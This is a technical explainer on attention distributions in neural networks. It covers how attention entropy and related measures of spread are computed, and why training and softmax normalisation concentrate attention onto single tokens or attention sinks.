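# Entropy and L2 penalties on attention: why attention collapses onto one token and how regularisation spreads it

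## What is an attention distribution, and how is its spread measured?

Attention is an operation in neural networks that computes a weighted combination of the parts of an input. These parts, called tokens, are words or pieces of words in a text, or patches in an image. For each combination, the network computes one non-negative weight per token, and the weights sum to one. These weights form an attention distribution. They may be equal across all tokens or concentrated almost entirely on one, and training often pushes them toward a single token. Some researchers add a penalty to the training objective to spread the weights out again, while others add the opposite penalty to sharpen them. Both approaches need a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and the several measures in use can disagree badly.

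### From logits to weights

Softmax attention comes from machine translation. Most early neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, which worked poorly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word. Before producing each French word, their English-to-French system scored every English word's vector against its current state, turned the scores into weights, and used the weighted average of the vectors. With training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

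The form that most language models now use is the one that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built into the transformer. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key. The results are the attention logits $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The softmax function turns them into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

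$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The weights depend only on the differences between logits. Four equal logits give four weights of 0.25. If one logit is 1.95 above the other three, its token gets a weight of 0.7, and if it is 4.57 above them, the weight is 0.97. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ limits these gaps. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so with keys of length 64 the undivided logits would have a standard deviation of 8, which is enough to put almost all the weight on one token.

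One set of query, key and value matrices makes up a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs. A model stacks layers, each working on the vectors produced by the previous one. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and six layers in the part of the model that encodes the input. Models that generate text from left to right set the logits of tokens that come after the query to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. Queries later in the text therefore have more tokens available to them.

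A transformer's self-attention produces one attention distribution for each query in each head of each layer. The base version of BERT, a transformer pre-trained on English text, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a passage of 128 tokens produces 144 × 128 = 18,432 distributions.

Attention pooling produces just one attention distribution per input. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) was motivated by medical images in which a doctor has labelled the whole image but nobody has labelled the parts. The model turns each patch into a vector $h_k$ and computes a logit $w^\top \tanh(V h_k)$ with a learned matrix $V$ and a learned vector $w$. It then applies softmax over the patches to get weights $a_k$, and passes the weighted average $\sum_k a_k h_k$ to a classifier. There is no query token, because $w$ is the same for every input. The weights sum to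 one so that the result doesn't depend on how many patches an image has.

A pooling weight is easier to interpret than a transformer's attention weight. The classifier receives only the weighted average, and in Ilse and colleagues' model each $h_k$ comes from a single patch. In a transformer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions after the first layer, so a large weight on a position in layer 8 is not simply a large weight on the word at that position.

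### Six numbers for spread

The usual measure is attention entropy:

$$H(a) = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Terms with zero weight count as zero, and entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share the weight equally. Dividing by $\log n$ gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

The sum of squared weights, $\sum_i a_i^2$, moves the other way, from $1/n$ for a uniform distribution to 1 for a fully collapsed one. It equals $1/n$ plus the squared distance from the uniform distribution, so an L2 penalty on attention weights penalises distance from uniformity. The largest weight, $\max_i a_i$, is an even simpler measure.

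The entropy $H$ and the sum of squares $\sum_i a_i^2$ can each be converted into an "effective number of tokens", using $\exp(H)$ and $1/\sum_i a_i^2$ respectively. Each formula gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy or sum of squares. If $k$ tokens share the weight equally and the rest get none, both equal $k$. Ecologists use both formulas to count the effective number of species in a habitat, and political scientists use the second to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

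| Measure | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy $H$, in nats | 1.386 | 0.940 | 0.168 |
| Normalised entropy $H/\log 4$ | 1 | 0.678 | 0.121 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.941 |
| Largest weight | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| $\exp(H)$ | 4 | 2.56 | 1.18 |
| $1/\sum_i a_i^2$ | 4 | 1.92 | 1.06 |

Every measure ranks these three distributions in the same order, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the measure. The entropy-based count is always at least as large as the count based on squared weights, because small weights contribute more to entropy, which uses a logarithm, than to a sum of squares.

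This hardly matters with four tokens but matters a lot with hundreds. Suppose one token keeps its weight of 0.7, but the remaining 0.3 is split equally among 511 other tokens instead of three. The largest weight stays the same and $1/\sum_i a_i^2$ barely changes (2.04), but $\exp(H)$ rises to about 12. Raw entropy rises from 0.94 to 2.48 nats, which suggests spreading, while normalised entropy falls from 0.68 to 0.40, which suggests concentration. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides entropy by $\log n$ to remove its mechanical growth with context length. That correction is exact for uniform attention but overcorrects for one dominant token with a long tail. Comparisons between texts of different lengths therefore need some care, whichever version of entropy a study reports.

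The choice of which tokens to count can affect the measured spread as much as the choice of formula. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured an average entropy of 1.21 nats, equivalent to 3.4 tokens. Leaving out the first token of each text, an attention sink that held 0.708 of the attention on average, raised the figure to 2.61 nats, or 13.6 tokens. A reader could therefore describe the same model's attention as highly concentrated or fairly diffuse, depending on which figure they had seen.

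None of these measures depends on *which* tokens get the weight, so shuffling the weights among the tokens leaves every number in the table unchanged. For image transformers, *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) pairs entropy with the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, since a low-entropy head may attend to a nearby patch or a distant one. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the attention is useful. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) compares two regimes in small transformers, one with short correlation lengths and one with long. Entropy grew with sequence length at nearly the same rate in both (roughly as the length to the power 0.27), so it could not separate relevant attention from irrelevant.

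Attention entropy also differs from the entropy of a language model's next-word prediction, which measures uncertainty about the output. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between the two across 97,995 generated tokens.

### Averaging heads before or after

A layer has many heads, so measuring its spread with one number requires averaging over them, and the result depends on whether we average the heads' entropies or their distributions. For example, in a layer with two heads and two tokens, one head might put all its weight on the first token, (1, 0), and the other all its weight on the second, (0, 1). Each head has entropy 0, so their mean entropy is also 0, which indicates complete collapse. Averaging the distributions first gives (0.5, 0.5), which has entropy $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two tokens.

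This holds beyond the example because entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies. The gap grows as the heads' distributions differ more, up to the logarithm of the number of heads. If twelve heads each collapse onto a different token, their averaged distribution has an entropy of 2.48 nats, about half the maximum for a 128-token passage. A penalty on head-averaged entropy could therefore fall during training without any single head spreading its attention.

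Current work uses both conventions. Santiago Toledo and Martínez compute the entropy for each query and head, then average. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) also averages normalised entropies over heads and layers. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) also compute entropies before averaging, and report an average for each of BERT's 144 heads. Li and colleagues first average the attention distributions of the heads in one layer, then compute the entropy of the result.

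Some studies process the weights further before computing entropy. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022), which uses a penalty to spread attention, averages the heads and then applies softmax a second time, to the averaged weights. Since these lie between 0 and 1, the second softmax flattens them severely. An averaged distribution with all its weight on one of four tokens gets a normalised entropy of 0.91, and with 128 tokens the figure is 0.998. *DeCoDrift* (Tabib, Bayzid and Rahman, 2026), a study of image segmentation, makes attention look more concentrated than it is. It averages the heads and rescales the result so that the smallest weight becomes zero, which gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) an entropy of zero. Values of "attention entropy" from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for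 the same model.

### Attention maps as explanations

An attention map displays attention weights against the input. For self-attention it is usually a grid, with a row for each query, a column for each token and a shade for each weight. For attention pooling it is a single strip of highlighted words or a heat map laid over an image. Bahdanau and colleagues printed such grids for their translation system and recommended them as an intuitive way to inspect it. The grids were easy to believe because most of the weight ran down the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, and the pattern reversed where French reverses the order, as in "zone économique européenne" for "European Economic Area". The model also produced the weights with every prediction, in units a reader could understand. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit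 of self-attention, and Ilse and colleagues proposed showing doctors the highly weighted regions along with a diagnosis. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found single heads that matched grammar closely, including one whose most heavily weighted word was the correct verb for 86.8% of direct objects.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares attention weights with the output of a conventional word-alignment program and warns that attention may produce alignments that match neither that output nor intuition. Clark and colleagues call attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, namely how much one word counts in computing the next vector for another. A weight does have that meaning, but it describes only one average inside one head, and people who look at an attention map generally want to know why the model gave its answer.

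*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for an attention map means how closely it matches what they would mark as the reasons for the answer. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, which for an attention map means how accurately it shows what the output depends on. A map can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. Asking people whether the explanation looks right would not expose the problem, because their answers measure plausibility.

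## Where does attention settle on one token, and when is that a fault?

Attention concentrates on a few tokens in several different situations, which papers often describe in the same words. A pathology classifier may put most of its pooling weight on ten patches of a slide. A transformer's attention entropy may drop while its training loss spikes, or it may drop because a head has learned which earlier token to copy. In many large language models, hundreds of heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A penalty that spreads attention does not distinguish between these cases, so anyone who adds one needs to know which are harmful.

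### Ten patches out of thousands

The most direct criticism of concentrated attention comes from pathology. A scanned tissue slide can measure 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, so classifiers cut it into patches and combine them by attention pooling, often in the form that Ilse and colleagues proposed. Training sets typically hold only a few hundred slides, which makes overfitting likely. In *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the ten largest patch weights added up to more than 0.85 on all three of their datasets. A slide usually has far more than ten relevant patches. In CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph node slides, 129 of the 155 slides with tumours contain between 10 and 20,000 cancerous patches.

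On one dataset, they also found that validation loss was higher at points in training where entropy was lower. This is weak evidence that concentration causes overfitting, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

During training, their method sets each of the ten largest weights to zero with some probability and rescales the rest to sum to one, which spreads attention without a penalty. On CAMELYON16, this lowered the sum of the ten largest weights from 0.87 to 0.6 and improved classification. The best masking probability was 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the dataset. Masking all ten every time gave worse results than the best random masking on all three datasets, and worse results than no masking on two of them. Leaving the random masking on at test time also slightly lowered 11 of 12 scores. The top patches evidently held information that the classifier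 needed, but without masking it learned from little else.

The complete method, ACMIL, also runs several attention branches in parallel and penalises similarity between their maps. With one set of image features, it raised the AUC on CAMELYON16 from 0.790 to 0.841 (AUC measures ranking quality, and guessing scores 0.5). In the ablations, the branches helped more than the masking did on all three datasets. Random masking also resembles dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of a network, so some of its benefit may not come from spreading attention. Attention can also be spread too far. Mean pooling, which gives every patch the same weight, scored only 0.597 on the same data.

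### When entropy falls during training

Some transformer training runs become unstable as attention entropy drops towards zero, a pattern that Zhai and colleagues (2023) named entropy collapse. But entropy also drops when training is going well.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer on a puzzle with a known correct attention pattern. The input is 16 random bits. Each of the 16 output bits depends on three particular input bits (it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1), which the model has to discover. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and fell abruptly each time the model learned the rule for another output bit. During one of these falls, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads dropped sharply, and their attention maps changed from roughly uniform to the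 correct pattern for one output bit. When the researchers added a bonus for the correct tokens to the attention logits, the model learned the whole puzzle smoothly and almost at once, so the difficulty had been in finding the sparse pattern.

Uniform attention over 16 tokens has an entropy of 2.77 nats, while equal attention to the three relevant tokens has an entropy of 1.10 nats. A penalty that spreads attention would therefore have worked against the solution in these heads.

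Baherwani and colleagues saw similar jumps in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. The ability to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, one of the tasks, appeared suddenly, at different points in different training runs. It appeared as heads that had spread their attention roughly evenly began attending to the previous token or to the token that should be copied. To test whether the attention patterns were responsible, the researchers took the patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. A copying head needs to be sharp because any weight on other tokens blends their content into the copy.

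An entropy curve alone does not show whether a run is failing or learning something. A reader also needs to know what the loss did at the same time.

### Attention sinks

In large language models, much of the concentration falls on tokens that have nothing worth copying. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, encountered this while trying to save memory. When Llama-2-13B read a book with only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens stored, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Storing the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model depended on their position and hardly at all on their meaning.

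Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks and traced them to softmax. The weights must sum to one, so even when a query matches nothing in the text, its weight has to go somewhere. The opening tokens are visible to nearly every later query, which makes them easy to train as sinks.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the weight on the first token, averaged over queries, exceeds 0.3. By this measure 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink on ordinary text, and 91% still do on random tokens. They then trained small models of about 60 million parameters to find out when sinks form:

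- Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. They came later and were weaker with a small learning rate, and they did not form when training data was scarce.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, encouraged them. The share of heads with a sink rose from 15% without it to 41% at a strength of 0.5, although validation loss also got slightly worse. Much stronger decay ruined the model, and the sinks disappeared.
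- When every training text had the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token.
- When each head had an extra learned key with a value of zero, the sink moved to that key and validation loss hardly changed (3.72 against 3.73).
- When sigmoid weights that need not sum to one replaced softmax, sinks almost vanished. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to one brought them back.

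The last result supports the softmax explanation. The extra key shows why sinks need not distort a head's output. A sink token's key aligns with most queries, but its value vector is small, so a large weight on it adds little to the output.

Sinks often coincide with a few enormous numbers inside the model, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, up to four of the about 40,000 numbers in a middle layer's vectors are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and in later layers attention gathers on those same tokens. Setting the four numbers to zero at one layer cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts left accuracy at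 68.94%. The model depends on these numbers, but they work as constants that hold no information about the particular text.

Sinks can exist without very large activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied one design choice at a time. An extra normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in that model. Other models lack one or another of these components and still have sinks, so no single mechanism explains them all.

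### What a sink does

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows how attending to one token can be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, compare the head to an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the beginning of the text, which serves as a sink. The marker has the smallest value vector, so the head then adds almost nothing.

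For a simplified version of this behaviour, Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention has no alternative. The task is to output the average of the tokens so far at one trigger position and zero everywhere else, not counting the opening token in the average. The core of the argument for a one-layer model is short:

1. The opening token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value must be zero.
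2. A later token that is not the trigger must also output zero. Its weights sum to one, so either they all go to the opening token or some go to content tokens whose values are zero.
3. Content tokens cannot have values of zero, because the model needs those values to compute the average at the trigger.
4. All the weight must therefore go to the opening token at every position except the trigger.

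The full theorem shows that models with small errors must put nearly all the weight on the opening token. For deeper models, it guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also showed that attention based on ReLU, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the same task with no weight on the opening token.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help keep tokens distinct. Each attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and over many layers this can erase the differences between them. A head that attends to a sink adds little to this mixing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word (such as "greatest" to "best") altered the other tokens' vectors much more when the researchers removed the opening marker. They predict stronger sinks in larger models, and the Llama 3.1 family fits. The share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was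 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. They also predict more sinks in models trained on longer texts. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token texts and became common as the texts got longer.

Results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks mainly protect long texts from too much mixing. In their larger models, raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the share of heads with a sink, at 42% and 46%. They then excluded roughly the first 1,000 positions of each text from the training loss, so that the model was trained to predict only with a long context. The share fell to 13%, and perplexity stayed at 10.1, although this model should have needed that protection most. They concluded that sinks let heads ignore distant text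 when nearby words are enough.

Both accounts treat a sink as a way of switching a head off, but they disagree about when this is needed. There is good evidence that sinks serve this purpose. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a learned gate that could scale down its output depending on the current input, only 6.4% of heads had sinks and perplexity was again 10.1. Some released models instead have a component designed to take attention that would otherwise go to a sink token. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that in gpt-oss-20b, an extra logit that belongs to no token takes 34% to 48% of the attention.

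### A sink is not the same as low entropy

A sink is a token that receives a lot of weight from many queries. Attention has low entropy when each query puts most of its weight on one token, which may differ from query to query. In the two matrices below, each row is one query's attention distribution over three tokens, and every query can attend to all three.

$$
\text{Sink: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}
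\qquad
\text{Low entropy: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

In the sink matrix, every query gives the first token a weight of 0.6, yet each row has an entropy of 0.95 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10. In the low-entropy matrix, every row has an entropy of zero, but all three tokens receive the same total weight, so none is a sink.

Comparing the average of the row entropies with the entropy of the average row distinguishes the two matrices. For the sink matrix, both values are 0.95. For the low-entropy matrix, the first is 0 and the second is 1.10. The second value minus the first measures how much the attended token depends on the query. This difference is zero for the sink matrix, where every query has the same attention distribution, and as large as it can be for the low-entropy matrix.

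A penalty on low row entropy would be very small for this sink and at its maximum for the other matrix, even if that matrix's heads were correctly copying one token each. Many real sinks are stronger than 0.6 and also have low row entropy, so the penalty applies to them too, but it still cannot distinguish them from copying. In attention pooling the matrix has only one row, so a sink and copying cannot be told apart within a single input.

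### What would show that concentration does harm?

A sink may be harmful in one way but not in another. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* lists problems that earlier studies attribute to sinks, including lower accuracy, trouble storing a model in low-precision numbers, and attention maps that the sink dominates.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that sinks can distort the attention maps of models that answer questions about images while having little effect on the answers. In seven of the ten models tested, a few image tokens that were not on the object in question held between a quarter and four-fifths of the attention on the image. The researchers edited the keys of these tokens so that they no longer attracted attention, and left their values unchanged. In the four affected models with ordinary full attention,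 the freed weight went mostly to the sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The maps changed far more. In InternVL3.5-8B, the most attended image token was never on the right object before the edit, but was on it 72% of the time afterwards. When the researchers instead forced the freed attention onto the image, the weight on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve.

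The image sinks in the study's three Gemma-4 models look similar on the attention map, but their values are of ordinary size and they dominate the output of their layers. To judge how much a concentrated weight matters, a researcher therefore has to look at the value it multiplies as well as the map.

A trained model can come to rely on its sink. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the marker always in first place, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when they removed the marker. This does not show that a model trained without sinks would be worse, and the gated models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that it would not be. Reliance also varies with the type of model. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which masking the strongest sinks caused only minor losses in models that fill in a text over repeated passes. *Garbage Attention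 in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some of the heads that attend to the sink token may be expendable even where the token itself is essential.

To show convincingly that concentration harms accuracy, a study would need to compare models trained with and without it, on data that neither has seen. It would also need a control that regularises the model equally strongly without spreading attention, because otherwise a benefit like that of ACMIL's masking could come from the regularisation alone. Where the relevant tokens are known, a researcher can measure the weight on them directly instead of relying on entropy. This measurement is exact in the bit puzzle and approximate with pathologists' tumour outlines. On CAMELYON16, ACMIL raised a standard score for locating tumours from 0.399 to 0.423, which is modest evidence that some of the weight it moved went to tumour tissue.

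## Why does training push attention towards one token?

Training can concentrate attention even without a penalty that sharpens it. Sometimes one token has the best evidence, so any weight on the others makes the output worse. But attention can also concentrate when all tokens are equally useful, because the value of a token with slightly more weight improves faster and so attracts more weight. Once the logits are far apart, widening the gaps further makes the entropy of the softmax very low, and training may become unstable.

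### When a single token is the best choice

Suppose that each token's value is a single fixed number $u_i$, which measures its support for the correct answer. The output is then the attention-weighted average $\bar u = \sum_i a_i u_i$. If the loss falls linearly as $\bar u$ rises, the loss is lowest when all the attention is on the token with the most support. For example, with supports of 3, 1 and 0, equal weights give an output of 1.33, while full weight on the first token gives 3, which is the maximum because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

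The possible attention distributions over three tokens form a triangle, where each corner puts all the weight on one token. For any number of tokens, the shape is called a simplex. A linear loss and any loss that always falls as $\bar u$ rises both have their minimum at a corner. The second kind includes the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\bar u})$, the standard loss for choosing between two classes.

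Softmax cannot reach a corner with finite logits, so training never finishes the job. The effect of one logit on the output is

$$\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(u_i - \bar u).$$

Training therefore raises the logits of tokens with above-average support and lowers the rest. In the example with equal weights, the three slopes are 0.56, −0.11 and −0.44. The second token loses weight even though it supports the correct answer, because its support is below average. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same kind of baseline-subtracted gradient for attention trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

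A mixture is optimal when the output can overshoot its target. If the loss is $(\bar u - 2)^2$, no single token in the example gives the right output, but equal weights on the first two do. Averaging also reduces noise. If $n$ tokens each carry the same quantity plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 \sum_i a_i^2$, which is $n$ times larger when one token has all the weight than when the weights are equal. If the answer depends on facts held by two different tokens, putting all the weight on one discards the fact held by the other.

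### When values and logits learn together

In a real model, the values also change during training. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) shows that the attention weights still become unequal, even though training could keep them equal by giving every token the same useful value.

Their model is a single attention distribution with no input text, so training adjusts the logits $s_i$ and the value vectors $v_i$ directly. A fixed vector $\beta$, here of length 1, marks the correct direction, and $u_i$ is the dot product of $v_i$ with $\beta$. The loss is again $\log(1+e^{-\bar u})$. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

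The equations follow from the chain rule. The slope of the loss with respect to $\bar u$ is $-\gamma$, where $\gamma = 1/(1+e^{\bar u})$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. The slope of $\bar u$ is $a_i$ with respect to $u_i$ and $a_i(u_i - \bar u)$ with respect to $s_i$. Gradient descent moves against the slope of the loss, so the minus signs cancel:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma\, a_i, \qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt} = \gamma\, a_i\,(u_i - \bar u).$$

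Varre and colleagues print both equations with a minus sign in front, which would make the loss rise during training, but their proofs use the equations without it.

The first equation means that a token with more weight improves its value faster. The second repeats the corner argument that a token's logit rises when its support is above average. Varre and colleagues compare the term $u_i - \bar u$ to "fitness minus average fitness" in the replicator equation, a model of evolution in which types that do better than the population average increase their share. Here, unlike in that model, fitness itself grows with the share, so an early lead reinforces itself.

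A small calculation shows the loop at work. Take two tokens with equal logits and supports of 1 and 0, and apply the two equations in steps of size 1:

| Step | Support of token 1 | Support of token 2 | Weight on token 1 | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.547 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.34 | 0.586 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 0.45 | 0.620 | 0.75 |
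| 4 | 1.68 | 0.55 | 0.649 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 0.62 | 0.674 | 0.81 |

Both values improve equally in the first step because their weights are equal, but the logits move apart. From the second step on, token 1's value also improves faster.

Varre and colleagues prove that this continues. If all logits start at zero and all supports differ, the tokens never change their order, either in support or in weight, and the gaps in support keep growing. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$, with $Z = \sum_k e^{s_k}$,

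$$\frac{d}{dt}(u_i - u_j) = \gamma\,(a_i - a_j), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-s_j} - e^{-s_i}\right) = \frac{\gamma}{Z}\,(u_i - u_j).$$

A gap in weight between tokens widens the gap in their support, which in turn widens the gap in their logits, so none of these gaps can close. The loss tends to zero, and the weight on the token that started with the most weight tends to one. If the starting values are random, which token this is depends on chance.

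The approach to one is very slow. If $\delta$ is the smallest initial gap in support among $n$ tokens, the weight of any other token relative to the leader is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{\delta}{n}\int_0^t \gamma \, dt'}.$$

The integral is the total push from training so far. Under logistic loss it grows without limit, because a higher $\bar u$ always lowers the loss a little, but it grows only as fast as $\log t$. In the appendix, Varre and colleagues give a sharper rate for the other weights, which shrink as $1/(\log t)^2$. In the two-token example, the weight on token 1 reaches 0.9 after about 50 steps but takes about 70,000 to reach 0.99. For a training run of realistic length, the early drift matters more than the limit.

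### Fast values slow the process down

Varre and colleagues attribute the effect to the joint training of values and logits. That is right when the tokens start out equal, because the logits would not move if the values were fixed and equal. But when the tokens start out unequal, learning the values slows concentration. If the two supports in the example are fixed at 1 and 0, the weight on token 1 reaches 0.99 after about 200 steps, compared with 70,000 when they are learned. Learning better values lowers the loss, which leaves less to gain from changing the logits.

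Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, observed this trade-off in one-layer transformers. In their synthetic task, some tokens identify the class of a sequence and others appear in every class. When they gave the query and key matrices a higher learning rate than the output and value matrices, attention moved towards the informative tokens and predictions stayed as good. To find the cause, they held the share of attention on those tokens fixed and trained only the output and value matrices. With these two matrices separate, as in the standard design, a share of 0.2 was enough to bring the loss close to zero. Raising the share further helped for up to 100 epochs, but gained little beyond about 0.4. When they merged the two matrices into one, the loss fell more slowly and the incentive to sharpen attention lasted longer.

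On three real datasets, attention patterns also changed with the learning rates, while accuracy stayed about the same. Learning rates, as well as the task, can therefore affect how concentrated attention becomes, and two models with the same loss may have quite different attention maps.

### Why squared loss gives only partial concentration

Under squared loss, $\bar u$ has a target, and the push shrinks to zero as $\bar u$ approaches it. Varre and colleagues analyse this case with values that start at zero and logits that start slightly apart. With a target of 1, the same two equations hold, but $\gamma$ becomes $1 - \bar u$, which shrinks exponentially fast. The total push is therefore finite, and some weight stays on the other tokens. With two tokens and starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, training ends with weights of about 0.64 and 0.36.

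By the same reasoning, attention should concentrate more when training converges slowly, because the push lasts longer. Varre and colleagues confirmed this with regression problems that they made progressively harder to optimise. A loss based on the divergence between two probability distributions also gave weaker concentration than logistic loss.

Language models train with cross-entropy, which generalises logistic loss to many classes, but the stronger result also assumes that the correct answer is certain. If 10% of the labels in the two-token example were wrong, the best output would be $\bar u = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, and training would stop there, with a weight of about 0.79 on token 1. The next word in a text is rarely certain, so this mechanism alone would probably concentrate attention less in a language model than the theorem implies.

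The logit equation subtracts an average because normalisation divides the weights by their sum. In simulations, attention still collapsed onto one token under logistic loss when $s_i^2$ replaced $e^{s_i}$ before the division. It did not collapse with sigmoid weights and no division, because each weight could then rise without lowering the others.

### Tests in trained transformers

Varre and colleagues looked for the same effect in two-layer transformers trained on an induction task. Each sequence starts with random tokens. A symbol then points back to one of them, and the model has to produce the token that came after it. The model has nothing to look up at the random positions. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token at those positions. Softmax and other attention functions with positive weights that sum to one produced more such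 heads than functions without normalisation or with negative weights. They compared only models that solved the task with over 95% accuracy, so failed runs don't explain the difference.

The training loss mattered too. The main comparison included a small loss term for predictions at the random positions. Without it, almost no sinks formed with any attention function. Normalisation alone was therefore not enough to produce sinks; the loss also had to reward the heads for a steady output at positions where there was nothing to look up. The theory helps to explain why that output comes from one token, when an equal mixture of many could provide it just as well. If every query needs the same constant output, the feedback loop favours the same initial leader for all of them.

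To see whether the contrast holds at scale, they compared two released language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention. Both had the same hyperparameters and used the same amount of computation. On 1,000 text samples, the researchers measured the share of each head's total attention weight that went to its most heavily weighted token. The softmax model's attention was considerably more concentrated. This is consistent with the theory, but also with a simpler explanation, which is that softmax weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant.

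The remaining experiment comes closest to isolating the feedback loop. The vocabulary is divided into four separate groups of tokens, and every token in a sequence comes from the group that matches its label, so any one token is enough to classify the sequence and any attention distribution can solve the task. The researchers took two sequences with different labels and swapped their most-attended tokens. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, this single swap often flipped the prediction, even though all the other tokens still came from the original label's group. Attention had concentrated on one token although the task didn't require it, and this made the model fragile. The effect weakened as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

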